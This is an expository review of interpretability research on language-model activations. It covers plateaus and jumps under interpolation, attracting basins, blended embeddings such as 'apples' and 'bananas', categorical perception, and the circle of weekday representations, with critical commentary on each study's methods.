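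The researchers choose the number of regions, so it does not tell us how many features the model has. In Gemma, increasing the number produced more narrow regions, so one region in a coarse fit may be several in a finer one. Neighbouring Gaussians also may have no gap between them, because several overlapping Gaussians can cover a single curved region, much as overlapping discs can cover a crescent.

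Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the regions matter to the model's behaviour. In Gemma, they used the centres and directions to find and change information about a city, such as its continent. Using only the centres worked just as well, with 86 per cent accuracy for continent and 64 per cent for language. But for a task about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out the directions reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent. Some kinds of information therefore seem to depend only on which region an activation is in, while others depend on where it is within the region.

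They also moved an activation along the straight line towards a region's centre and had the model continue the words "I think that". They tried 15 values of α, the position along the line, and kept the one whose continuations best combined fluency with the intended concept. In Gemma, the typical score was about twice that of sparse-autoencoder features. This shows that the centres are useful targets for steering, but the score doesn't measure whether the concept appeared gradually or suddenly along the line, because it uses only the best α.

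## Interpolating between a language model's internal states

When researchers interpolate between two activations of a language model and record the output at each step, the output often changes little at first, then sharply over a short stretch near the middle, then little again. This jump shows that the model responds differently to the two activations. But these experiments usually measure the whole output, so a jump between the activations of two prompts doesn't show that the prompts share no features.

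### A jump between two flat stretches

Janiak and colleagues first tried their 50-step interpolation on six pairs of sentence fragments. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the three dissimilar pairs, including the one about the house at the end of the street, gave curves with a sharp jump between two flat stretches. The three similar pairs gave nearly straight lines. One of the similar pairs was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same fragment ending in "dust".

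Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one. The conclusion about similar prompts is weaker because each curve shows the distance divided by its final value, so it ends at 1 however little the output changes in total. A straight line could therefore be a gentle slope inside one stable region, or it could mean that there are no stable regions nearby. Untrained models also give nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that stable regions are absent. The distances before division would help to tell these cases apart.

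It is also unclear what makes a pair dissimilar. One dissimilar pair was "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and "… call him". "Her" and "him" are about as close in meaning as "mist" and "dust", but the model's top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The jump may therefore depend more on what the model predicts next than on what the words mean. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

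The larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages and five models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The median curve was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, although the sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model.

A median curve can sharpen because more pairs have a jump or because each jump gets steeper. To investigate this, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices of activation space through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs of those three. In an untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. During training, they separated into solid patches with increasingly narrow borders, and in a few slices one patch appeared to split into two.

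These patches are much larger than the linear regions created by a network's on-off units, since a path that crossed one border between patches typically changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of those units. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump in the middle.

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They give no details. The exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every method, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B in 2026 by interpolating along arcs instead of straight lines.

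### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel described the flat stretches a few months before Janiak and colleagues and called them activation plateaus. They took activations from an early layer of GPT2-small and rotated them towards random targets while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The targets were random in both cases, so the difference came from the starting points.

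Heimersheim and Mendel's main plots used KL divergence, which can produce a plateau by itself. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-like curve from it even when they changed the activation at the end of the model, where no layers remained to create a step. But KL divergence can't account for the whole result, because the random starting points showed no plateau under the same measure. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the effect in distances between late-layer activations.

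Giglemiani and colleagues measured where the jump occurs on 1,000 paths between real activations in GPT2-small. The output usually changed fastest between 30 and 70 per cent of the way along, and at 52 per cent on average. They suggest that the model treats a mixture with up to 30 per cent of B as a noisy version of A, and vice versa. They also point out that the output starts changing immediately, at a steady rate that varies from path to path, and speeds up later, so the plateaus are not really flat. The size of a plateau therefore depends on how much change the experimenter chooses to ignore.

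*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), an undergraduate thesis proposal, makes this choice part of its definition of a plateau. The definition starts with the set of all activations whose output is within a distance r of the output for an activation a. This set may have several separate pieces, and the plateau of a is the connected piece that contains a. The plateau for a larger r contains the plateau for a smaller r, much as lowering the threshold on a feature's score enlarges its region.

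Nonaka's definition helps separate the findings of an interpolation experiment from what must be true anyway. If the outputs for A and B are 10 units apart, B can't belong to A's plateau for any r up to 10, whichever path joins them. Because the network is continuous, the output's distance from A's output must also take every value between 0 and 10 along the path. The experimental finding is that most of this change happens in a short part of the path. Even a random network has plateaus under Nonaka's definition, because the definition doesn't require the output to be flat inside a plateau and steep at its edge.

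### How the layers build up a jump

Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activation after every layer of GPT-2 Large to see how the jump develops. The curve grew steeper gradually, and no single layer caused the jump. If each layer stretched distances near the boundary by only 10 per cent more than distances elsewhere, the effect would compound over 30 layers to a factor of about 17.

Shinkle and Heimersheim then tested which part of the layer does the stretching, and found that variation in the feedforward blocks produces nearly all of it in this model. When they replaced the output of each feedforward block with its average over the whole path, so that it no longer varied with α, the plateaus disappeared. The plateaus remained when they did the same to the attention blocks. Attention had been a plausible candidate because its weights come from a softmax, so a steadily changing score can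 leave a weight close to 0 for a long time and then move it rapidly towards 1.

### Testing single directions against mixtures

If plateaus help a network ignore noise while still responding to features, a push that strengthens one feature should end a plateau sooner than an equally large push spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction by comparing single directions with mixtures of two.

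One set of candidate feature directions came from contrasting prompts. The gender direction, for example, was the average difference between the activations for prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Directions were computed this way for 14 concepts, including wealth and tense, as well as for 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The activations of 30 unrelated five-token prompts were then rotated towards one direction, another, and mixtures of the two, and the angle at which the plateau ended was recorded in each case.

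They model the effect of a push as depending on

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the push in the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. Suppose we rescale both directions so that a push of size 1 in either one alone is just enough to end the plateau. The edge of the plateau is then the curve

|x₁|ᵖ + |x₂|ᵖ = 1.

At p = 2, this is a circle, so a mixture ends the plateau at the same size as a single direction. As p increases, the curve bulges outwards at the diagonals and approaches a square, and mixtures need a larger push. An even mixture of size m has x₁ = x₂ = m/√2. Substituting these into the equation gives

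m = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

For example, m is 1 at p = 2, about 1.12 at p = 3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows. The last column below applies this formula to the average exponents that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder units | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
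| Found by maximising the effect on a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

If the output changed in proportion to the push, the squared distance it moved would be a quadratic function of the push, so we would expect an exponent of 2. A quadratic function can single out at most as many separate directions as the space has dimensions, and if it is equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions, it may be just as sensitive to their mixtures. Under superposition, a network has more features than dimensions, so the exponent would have to be above 2 for the output to be more sensitive to all the features than to their mixtures.

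Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and varied the layer, threshold and output measure. The average exponent for contrasting prompts stayed above 2 in all these tests, ranging from 2.24 to 2.63. Turning the directions gradually towards random ones lowered the typical exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is small, though, since a mixture of two contrast directions needs only about 6 per cent more push than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger because their directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this in a small artificial network whose features they knew, where the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. This drop makes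 their argument plausible, but the artificial network has only two layers and works quite differently from a language model.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

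### Barriers between natural activations

A jump between A and B would be less interesting if any two points with realistic statistics produced one. To test this, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues compared pairs of real activations with pairs of synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026).

Finlayson and colleagues extend the constant-length arc into a full circle around the origin, which passes through one activation and the direction of a second. They then send the circle through several layers and measure its speed, or how far the output moves for a small change in the angle. Compared with the rest of the circle, the layers squeeze nearby points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

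Real activations lay in stretches of low speed, which Finlayson and colleagues call attracting basins. Between two real activations, the speed typically rose to a peak and fell again, so each had its own basin, with a barrier in between. Synthetic activations also lay in basins, but two of them usually shared one.

Finlayson and colleagues used two kinds of synthetic activation. Gaussian activations are random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. To make shuffled activations, they shuffled each coordinate separately across the real activations, which preserves the spread of values in each coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates. They then tried to tell real pairs from synthetic pairs using only barrier height. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly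 chosen synthetic pair. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Real pairs against shuffled pairs | Real pairs against Gaussian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |

This is strong evidence that the barriers depend on something specific to real activations, beyond their average and covariance. The difference took several layers to develop. After one layer, the speed curves for real and synthetic activations looked much the same, which is consistent with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

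The real pairs came from random positions in random documents, so most of them probably had little in common. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Similar pairs matter most for deciding whether a feature is continuous. Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity all the way round a fitted curve for sets of related values such as the weekdays.

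### Moving from English to Chinese

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins that correspond to languages. They averaged Llama's layer 16 activations separately for Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek. The differences between these averages gave one direction from English to Chinese and another from English to Greek. They then moved real activations in these two directions and mapped how much layers 16 to 19 stretched the space.

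The maps had three basins, one for each language's activations. The English basin was by far the largest, and the Chinese and Greek basins filled the rest of the map. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a hint that English is the model's main language, which would fit its mostly English training text.

The basins also matched the model's output. As Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most likely next token changed from English to Chinese. They used the basins to improve steering. The usual method adds the same multiple of the English-to-Chinese direction to every activation, which may push some too far and others not far enough. Their method adjusts the size of the push for each activation so that the activation lands where the speed is lowest in the neighbouring basin.

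| How the size of the push was chosen | Chinese output, Wikipedia | Chinese output, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | 59% | 59% |
| Best fixed multiple on 1,000 test cases | 68% | 75% |
| Lowest speed in the neighbouring basin | 69% | 78% |
| Best possible choice for each activation | 79% | 82% |

Each percentage is the share of 10,000 English activations after which the most likely next token was Chinese. Aiming for the basin beat the best fixed multiple by only one to three percentage points. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as evidence that the basins play an active part in the model's computation. It is at least evidence that the speed curve helps predict where the output will change, since the method almost never had to fall back on the fixed multiple.

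### Why there might be plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because theories of computation in superposition predict them. If a network has more features than dimensions, its feature directions overlap, and each active feature slightly activates many others. Without error correction, this interference would build up from layer to layer. A threshold that blocks small signals and lets large ones through would remove most of it.

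A threshold would also explain why plateaus surround real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that about 100 of perhaps 20,000 features are active in a typical activation. A random push adds a little to many inactive features. As long as each stays below the threshold, the output hardly changes.

A commenter on their post objected that any good model should have plateaus, with or without superposition. For example, a model may see the same exam question after different sets of worked examples. Its activations will differ slightly, but the correct answer is the same, so a model that gets it right must be insensitive to such differences. Activations far from any that ordinary text produces have no correct answer, and nothing in training makes the model's output stable around them.

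Heimersheim accepted that plateaus alone don't establish superposition, but replied that the objection explains why a model should ignore small changes without explaining how it does so. This seems right, and it means the two accounts are compatible, since a model could learn error correction because it is trained to give correct answers.

The exponents above 2 give some further support to error correction. The same reader suggested that a model is sensitive to certain directions because later layers read information along them. If those layers read it purely linearly, the exponent would be 2. Making a mixture less effective than its parts requires something non-linear, such as a threshold. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus themselves might reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

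They also mention that real activations may lie on a curved surface and that the layers may push nearby points back onto it. This would correct errors without treating each feature separately. Some of Finlayson and colleagues' results fit this account. Real activations usually grow moderately longer with each layer, whereas synthetic ones shrink in many layers. But synthetic activations gradually begin to grow like real ones as they pass through more of the model, as if the layers were moving them closer to where real activations lie.

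In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid and followed them through the remaining layers. Activations shifted in the lower layers tended to return towards their usual path, but those shifted in the late layers did not. This evidence is modest because the grid covered only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions and the comparison path came from a single short prompt.

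An experiment could distinguish the two forms of error correction by comparing mixtures of features that often occur together in text with mixtures of features that almost never do. If the layers push activations towards a surface of familiar ones, they should correct the unfamiliar mixtures more. If they apply a threshold to each feature, how often the features occur together should matter much less.

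Another form of correction is probably not the cause of plateaus. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine between the two contributions was typically around −0.2. They found this in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Janiak and colleagues list both GPT-2 and Phi among the families with stable regions, so plateaus can evidently form without this mechanism.

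### What a barrier implies about shared features

A barrier in the whole output means that at least one thing the model computes, though not necessarily everything, changes abruptly between two activations. The 1,000 pairs of book passages all shared some features, such as being English prose, yet the typical pair still had a jump. Two prompts that both end in "Tuesday" may have a barrier between them because one is likely to continue with a comma and the other with a time of day, even if the model represents "Tuesday" equally strongly along the entire path.

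A jump can also hide a feature that changes gradually. Suppose one feature moves the output 3 units at a constant rate along the path, and everything else moves it 10 units at right angles to this, all at once at the midpoint. The total distance is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4. The relative distance is 0.13 at α = 0.45 and 0.97 at α = 0.55, so the curve looks like two plateaus and a jump even though the feature changes steadily.

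The absence of a barrier is just as ambiguous. The curve between "mist" and "dust" was nearly straight even though the words have different meanings, perhaps because similar words are likely to follow them. Janiak and colleagues also changed the activation and measured the output at the same position, the last token, so a feature that matters only several words later might change abruptly without much effect on their curve.

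The readout therefore has to be specific to the feature being tested. The experiment with English and Chinese comes closest, because Finlayson and colleagues moved activations in a direction chosen for language and checked the language of the next token. The barrier they found coincided with a switch between the languages, which is good evidence that the model treats the two differently.

The maps show only two directions, both chosen to separate languages, so they do not establish that "Chinese" is a single connected region. There could be barriers between Chinese words in other directions, although these might only separate one Chinese word from another without splitting the region. An experimenter could test this by interpolating between two Chinese activations and checking whether the next token stays Chinese throughout, even if the token itself changes.

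## Blending inputs and asking the model about them

The easiest way to get a readout specific to one feature is to ask the model a question about it. With pictures, a researcher can change the input gradually, for example by turning a yellow disc orange, and repeat the question at each step. A written prompt can only contain "apples" or "bananas", so the researcher has to use a blend of the two token embeddings in place of the noun.

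### Between "apples" and "bananas"

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested blended inputs on six models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They interpolated linearly between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", and put the blend in the blank in "Are … red?" As the blend moved from apples to bananas, the answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether the blend was a fruit, Llama 3 answered "yes" at every point between the two.

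Marro and colleagues also asked for the blended fruit's most common colour. Around the middle of the path, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green". From this they conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. Suppose that a model gives the made-up probabilities below for the two real words, and that its logits at the midpoint are the averages of its logits for those words.

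| Colour | "apples" | "bananas" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% | 26% |
| Green | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Yellow | 5% | 70% | 29% |

Averaging logits favours answers that are plausible for both words. "Green" ranks second for each word but first at the midpoint, even though this model has no concept of a fruit between the two.

Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the blend, to check that it did not correspond to some third word, such as "pears". The only likely answers were words related to apples and bananas. This rules out a third word, but the models may still have treated the blend as one of the two original words.

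A blend of "cats" and "dogs" gave similar results. The models classified it as an animal all along the line, but whether they classified it as something that meows depended on its position. Marro and colleagues also blended logical operators, such as AND with OR, and report "fuzzy" operators with truth values between true and false. This result is weakened by the models' frequent errors on the ordinary operators. It is also ambiguous, because "true AND false" is false and "true OR false" is true, so a 50 per cent probability of "true" at the midpoint could reflect either a half-true value or uncertainty about which operator the input represents.

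Counting gives clearer intermediate values, since 3 and 2 lie between 4 and 1. Marro and colleagues gave Llama 3 a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. They then multiplied the weight of each "apple" in the attention calculation by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.1, and moved the words' positions closer together to match. The answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 questions of this kind and all six models, an average of 68 per cent of the expected numbers became the top answer at some point. If the answers had never changed, the figure would have been 26 per cent.

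### How smooth the answers are

For a larger test, Marro and colleagues chose 50 pairs of objects and asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair. One question was about a property both objects have, one about a property neither has, and two about properties only one has. They blended one object's question into the other's in 40 steps. They could do this only when the two questions had the same number of tokens, which was true in 59 per cent of cases.

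They measured the steepest slope of each answer's probability and divided it by the total range of that probability. If position runs from 0 to 1, a straight line scores 1. The average score was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. The transitions are therefore continuous but far from even. On the usual S-shaped curve for a choice between two answers, a score of 6.2 means that 80 per cent of the change happens in about 18 per cent of the path.

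The average may be misleading, though, because it includes questions with the same answer for both objects. If the probability of "yes" varies only between 98 and 99 per cent, dividing by that range can produce a steep slope even though the probability has barely changed.

In 21 per cent of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range between its values at the two ends. Marro and colleagues argue that simple interpolation can't explain this. But in the colour example, averaging logits raises the probability of green to 45 per cent, above its value for either word. The same can happen with yes-or-no questions, because the models can also give other answers. A fall from 97 per cent at the ends to 90 per cent in the middle would also count, and it might only mean that the model's answer was less certain.

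### Does the model pick one word?

Some reasoning methods feed blends of this kind to a model on purpose. In soft thinking, the model's next input is the average of the embeddings of the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the embedding of one chosen token. *Soft Thinking* (2025) acknowledges that models are not trained on such mixtures and that the mixtures can make their output unstable.

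Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that QwQ-32B's next prediction after a mixture was nearly the same as after the mixture's most likely token alone. Most of these mixtures are close to a single token, which makes the result less surprising. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured the average entropy of the mixture weights in the same model as 0.18 nats, about that of two tokens mixed 96 to 4.

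Wu and colleagues therefore made more balanced blends, with 60 per cent of one token and 40 per cent of another with a different meaning. They applied the model's final readout to its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. Both tokens were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the weaker one then faded. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues likewise found that ordinary models settle on one token early. Only small models trained from scratch to reason with vectors instead of words showed signs of keeping several possibilities open.

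This suggests another explanation for the sensible answers about apples and bananas. The model may treat the blend as "apples" up to some point and as "bananas" after it. Since both are fruits, it would output "fruit" throughout. This explains "green" less well, unless the model only partly chooses between the two words.

One could test this by asking several questions about the same blends, such as whether they are red, whether they are curved and whether people peel them before eating. If the model picks one word, all the answers should switch at about the same position.

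When two sentences are blended, different parts of the sentence can change at different points. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses SONAR, a system that turns sentences into vectors and back. Halfway between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library", SONAR produced "I like to walk in the park", which changes the activity but not the place. At the quarter and three-quarter points, it reproduced the nearer sentence. Because SONAR outputs words, its output can only change in steps, even if the vector's meaning changes gradually.

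The point in a blend where the switch happens is hard to compare between pairs of words, because an equal blend of two embeddings points closer to the longer one if their lengths differ. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) blended the embedding of a blank with an average of the embeddings of likely words. The two vectors were almost at right angles, and an equal blend pointed 60 per cent of the way from the blank towards the average.

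### Morphing pictures

With pictures, an experimenter can avoid meaningless midpoints by choosing the sequence well. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses three sequences of 11 images that change gradually from one concept to another. One goes from yellow to red, one stretches a line into a square, and one tips a standing man over until he is lying down. The images in between have ordinary meanings because orange things, rectangles and leaning men all exist.

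De Senneville and colleagues passed the images through the vision encoder of a vision-language model, which turns a picture into vectors, called embeddings, for the language model to read. To find a direction for each concept, they calculated which small changes in these embeddings would most affect the language model's answer to a question such as what colour the object is. In the plane of the two end concepts, each sequence of embeddings followed a straight line.

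De Senneville and colleagues point out that training with text could instead have split the visual representations into separate groups, one for each word. However, the straight line is only a projection, and the full path may curve in other directions. The sequences also stop at the vision encoder's output, so they do not show how the language model's later layers treat the intermediate images.

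Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, blended text embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit" and used an image generator to draw the results. They showed 300 of these pictures to people and to eight image classifiers. For both groups, the share of "rabbit" answers rose smoothly as the blend moved from duck to rabbit. The classifiers generally switched more sharply than people, and their switching point was further from the middle. But each share combines the answers to many pictures, so it could rise smoothly even if every picture looked clearly like one animal or the other.

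### Stretching near a boundary

People find it easier to hear the difference between "ba" and "da" than an equally large difference between two versions of "ba". Psychologists call this categorical perception. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2020) looked for it in image classifiers. The researchers morphed a handwritten 4 into a 9 using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, so that the steps in between still looked like handwriting. They measured the distance between the classifier's activations for neighbouring steps.

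Before training, the distances were roughly equal. After training, they peaked where the classifier switched from 4 to 9, and in a test with many pairs of digits, the peak was stronger in deeper layers. Another network, trained on cats and dogs, processed a loop of 28 images that went from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. In its last hidden layer, consecutive images were far apart only where the loop changed between cat and dog. In the first layers, the distances mostly followed pixel differences, and one of the largest jumps came where a tongue appeared.

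Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had predicted this from a theory of how a noisy network should represent categories. The network should minimise

½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) p(x) dx,

where p(x) is how common input x is, F_cat(x) measures how fast the probability of each category changes at x, and F_code(x) measures how fast the layer's activation changes there. If the network has only so much sensitivity to spread around, it should put more of it where the category is changing fastest, which is near the boundary.

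Language models show a similar effect with numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers in all six models tested. Distances did not increase in this way around 15 or at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures. The inputs were ordinary rather than blended, so blending can't have caused the effect.

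Only two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, switched their answers at or near 10 when asked whether a number had one digit or two. Hidden states can therefore be stretched at a boundary that does not show up in the model's answers. However, some of the other models tended to favour one answer position, so they may have failed because of the question format.

### Why some transitions look smooth and others abrupt

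These results seem to conflict with the jumps researchers find when they interpolate between internal states, but part of the conflict is only in the wording. Marro and colleagues call a transition smooth if it has no break, and their average slope of 6.2 would look like a jump on many plots.

The experiments also measure different things. "Is it a fruit?" has the same answer for apples and bananas, so its curve can stay flat even if the model's whole output changes abruptly. Apples and bananas are also more alike than two random passages from books, which may make the curves gentler.

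De Senneville and colleagues' image sequences look even because the team recorded the vectors before the language model's layers had processed them. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's classifiers, a given morph looked more abrupt in later layers. This does not explain the smooth answers about apples and bananas, because those blends pass through every layer of the model, which should make the change sharper.

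### When a blend counts as a concept

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such a midpoint always exists geometrically, which is not interesting in itself, but say it becomes relevant if it occupies a stable region, takes part in later computation, systematically changes the output, or responds consistently to steering.

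The conditions are worded so that meeting any one of them is enough, and two of them are too easy to meet. Any vector put in place of a word takes part in later computation. Because the network is continuous, its output will change in a repeatable way along almost any line, including one from "apples" to a random vector. Pierucci and colleagues recommend controls for steering experiments, such as random directions of matched size and reworded prompts. A useful control for the blend of apples and bananas would be to mix "apples" with a random vector and ask the model whether the result is a fruit. If the output is still "yes", then a "yes" for the apple-banana blend is not evidence of a concept between the two.

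The other two conditions are harder to meet, and Marro and colleagues did not test them. Stable regions tend to surround real activations, so a midpoint between unlike words may well fall on a border between two regions. De Senneville and colleagues used steering to change a model's answer to the intended colour in 83.5 per cent of tests with four common colours. This shows that their directions affect the model's answers, but the tests targeted named colours rather than points between them.

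A stricter test would check whether the model's answers about the blend differ from those predicted from the two words. Each prediction could be made by averaging the model's logits for the two words, as in the colour example. If the model represents a green fruit between apples and bananas, its other answers should fit that. For example, it should answer that the fruit is harder to spot in grass than a red apple or a yellow banana. If "green" appears only when the question is about colour, an average of two lists of colours is the better explanation.

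## Testing whether the circle of weekdays is continuous

A language model's average activations for the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle, and researchers disagree about whether the arcs between the days represent anything. Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the circle close to the model's output and found that the answers changed smoothly from one day to the next. Gupta and colleagues did the same at an early layer, but the output changed in seven steps. They also tested clock times, doubt between two days, and ordinary text, and none of these produced activations that filled the arcs. The evidence favours seven separate states, although weekdays are already a discrete concept.

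### Where the circle comes from

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the dictionary units that point in similar directions, and plotted what each group contributes to the activations. In both models, the plot for one group showed the weekdays in calendar order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months in the same way.

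Engels and colleagues then tested whether the circle affects the model's answers. They gave Mistral 7B 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and it completed 31 correctly. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt that started on that day. The position on the circle therefore contains most of the information needed to identify the day in later layers.

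Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points across the circle's plane, inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended on the angle. But they recorded only the top answer at each point, so their map would show seven wedges whether the change from one day to the next was gradual or sudden.

A circle of this kind does not require anything between the days. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces simple shapes such as circles in word-embedding models, which learn one vector for each word. To see why, suppose that the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, and falls as that number grows. Apart from what all seven days have in common, the flat map that best preserves these similarities puts day d,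 counting from 0 to 6, at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

The seven weekdays are evenly spaced points on a circle, and their positions can be calculated from the similarities among the seven words alone. The circle is therefore not evidence of a continuous ring.

### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days in their plots form clusters with nothing "between" them. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature does not require continuity, but continuity would have strengthened their case, because a feature scores as less clearly two-dimensional on one of their measures if many of its activations lie near a single straight line. If the days form seven tight, equally common clusters, a line through two of them covers two sevenths of the activations, far more than would lie near any one line if the activations were spread evenly around the circle.

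Engels and colleagues therefore wrote short texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and recorded Mistral 7B's activations at layer 30. They projected these onto the plane in which the activations for the seven day names alone vary most. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They conclude that the model can represent intermediate times at their expected places on the circle.

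This is suggestive, but they did not test phrases unrelated to time, which might move the activation just as far. They also did not test whether the shift affects the model's predictions.

The Mistral autoencoder also produced a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one of "winter" between December and January, so some positions between the named days and months are occupied. However, a weekend includes both Saturday and Sunday rather than being a time halfway between them. A word that resembles two neighbours equally would land between them even if the model had no continuous scale of time.

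### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?". They took activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, choosing a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. They then drew a spline through the seven weekday averages.

A second curve runs through the model's average outputs for the seven answers, with each output treated as a list of probabilities. This curve is also a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99. Straight-line distances between the activations correlated less closely with distances along the output curve, at 0.89.

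The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence about the arcs between days, because any two loops that pass through the same seven days in the same order, with fairly even spacing, will have a high correlation. Wurgaft and colleagues included points between the days, but they took them from the two splines and did not measure the model's outputs at the intermediate activations.

Steering is a more direct test. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation".

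To score each path, they measured how far its outputs strayed from the output curve. The distance between an output p and a point q on the curve is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical. They took the nearest q at each step and added up the distances. The average total was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line.

Some of the difference in scores may come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Steering along the spline changed only the 64 dimensions in which Wurgaft and colleagues had fitted it and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation.

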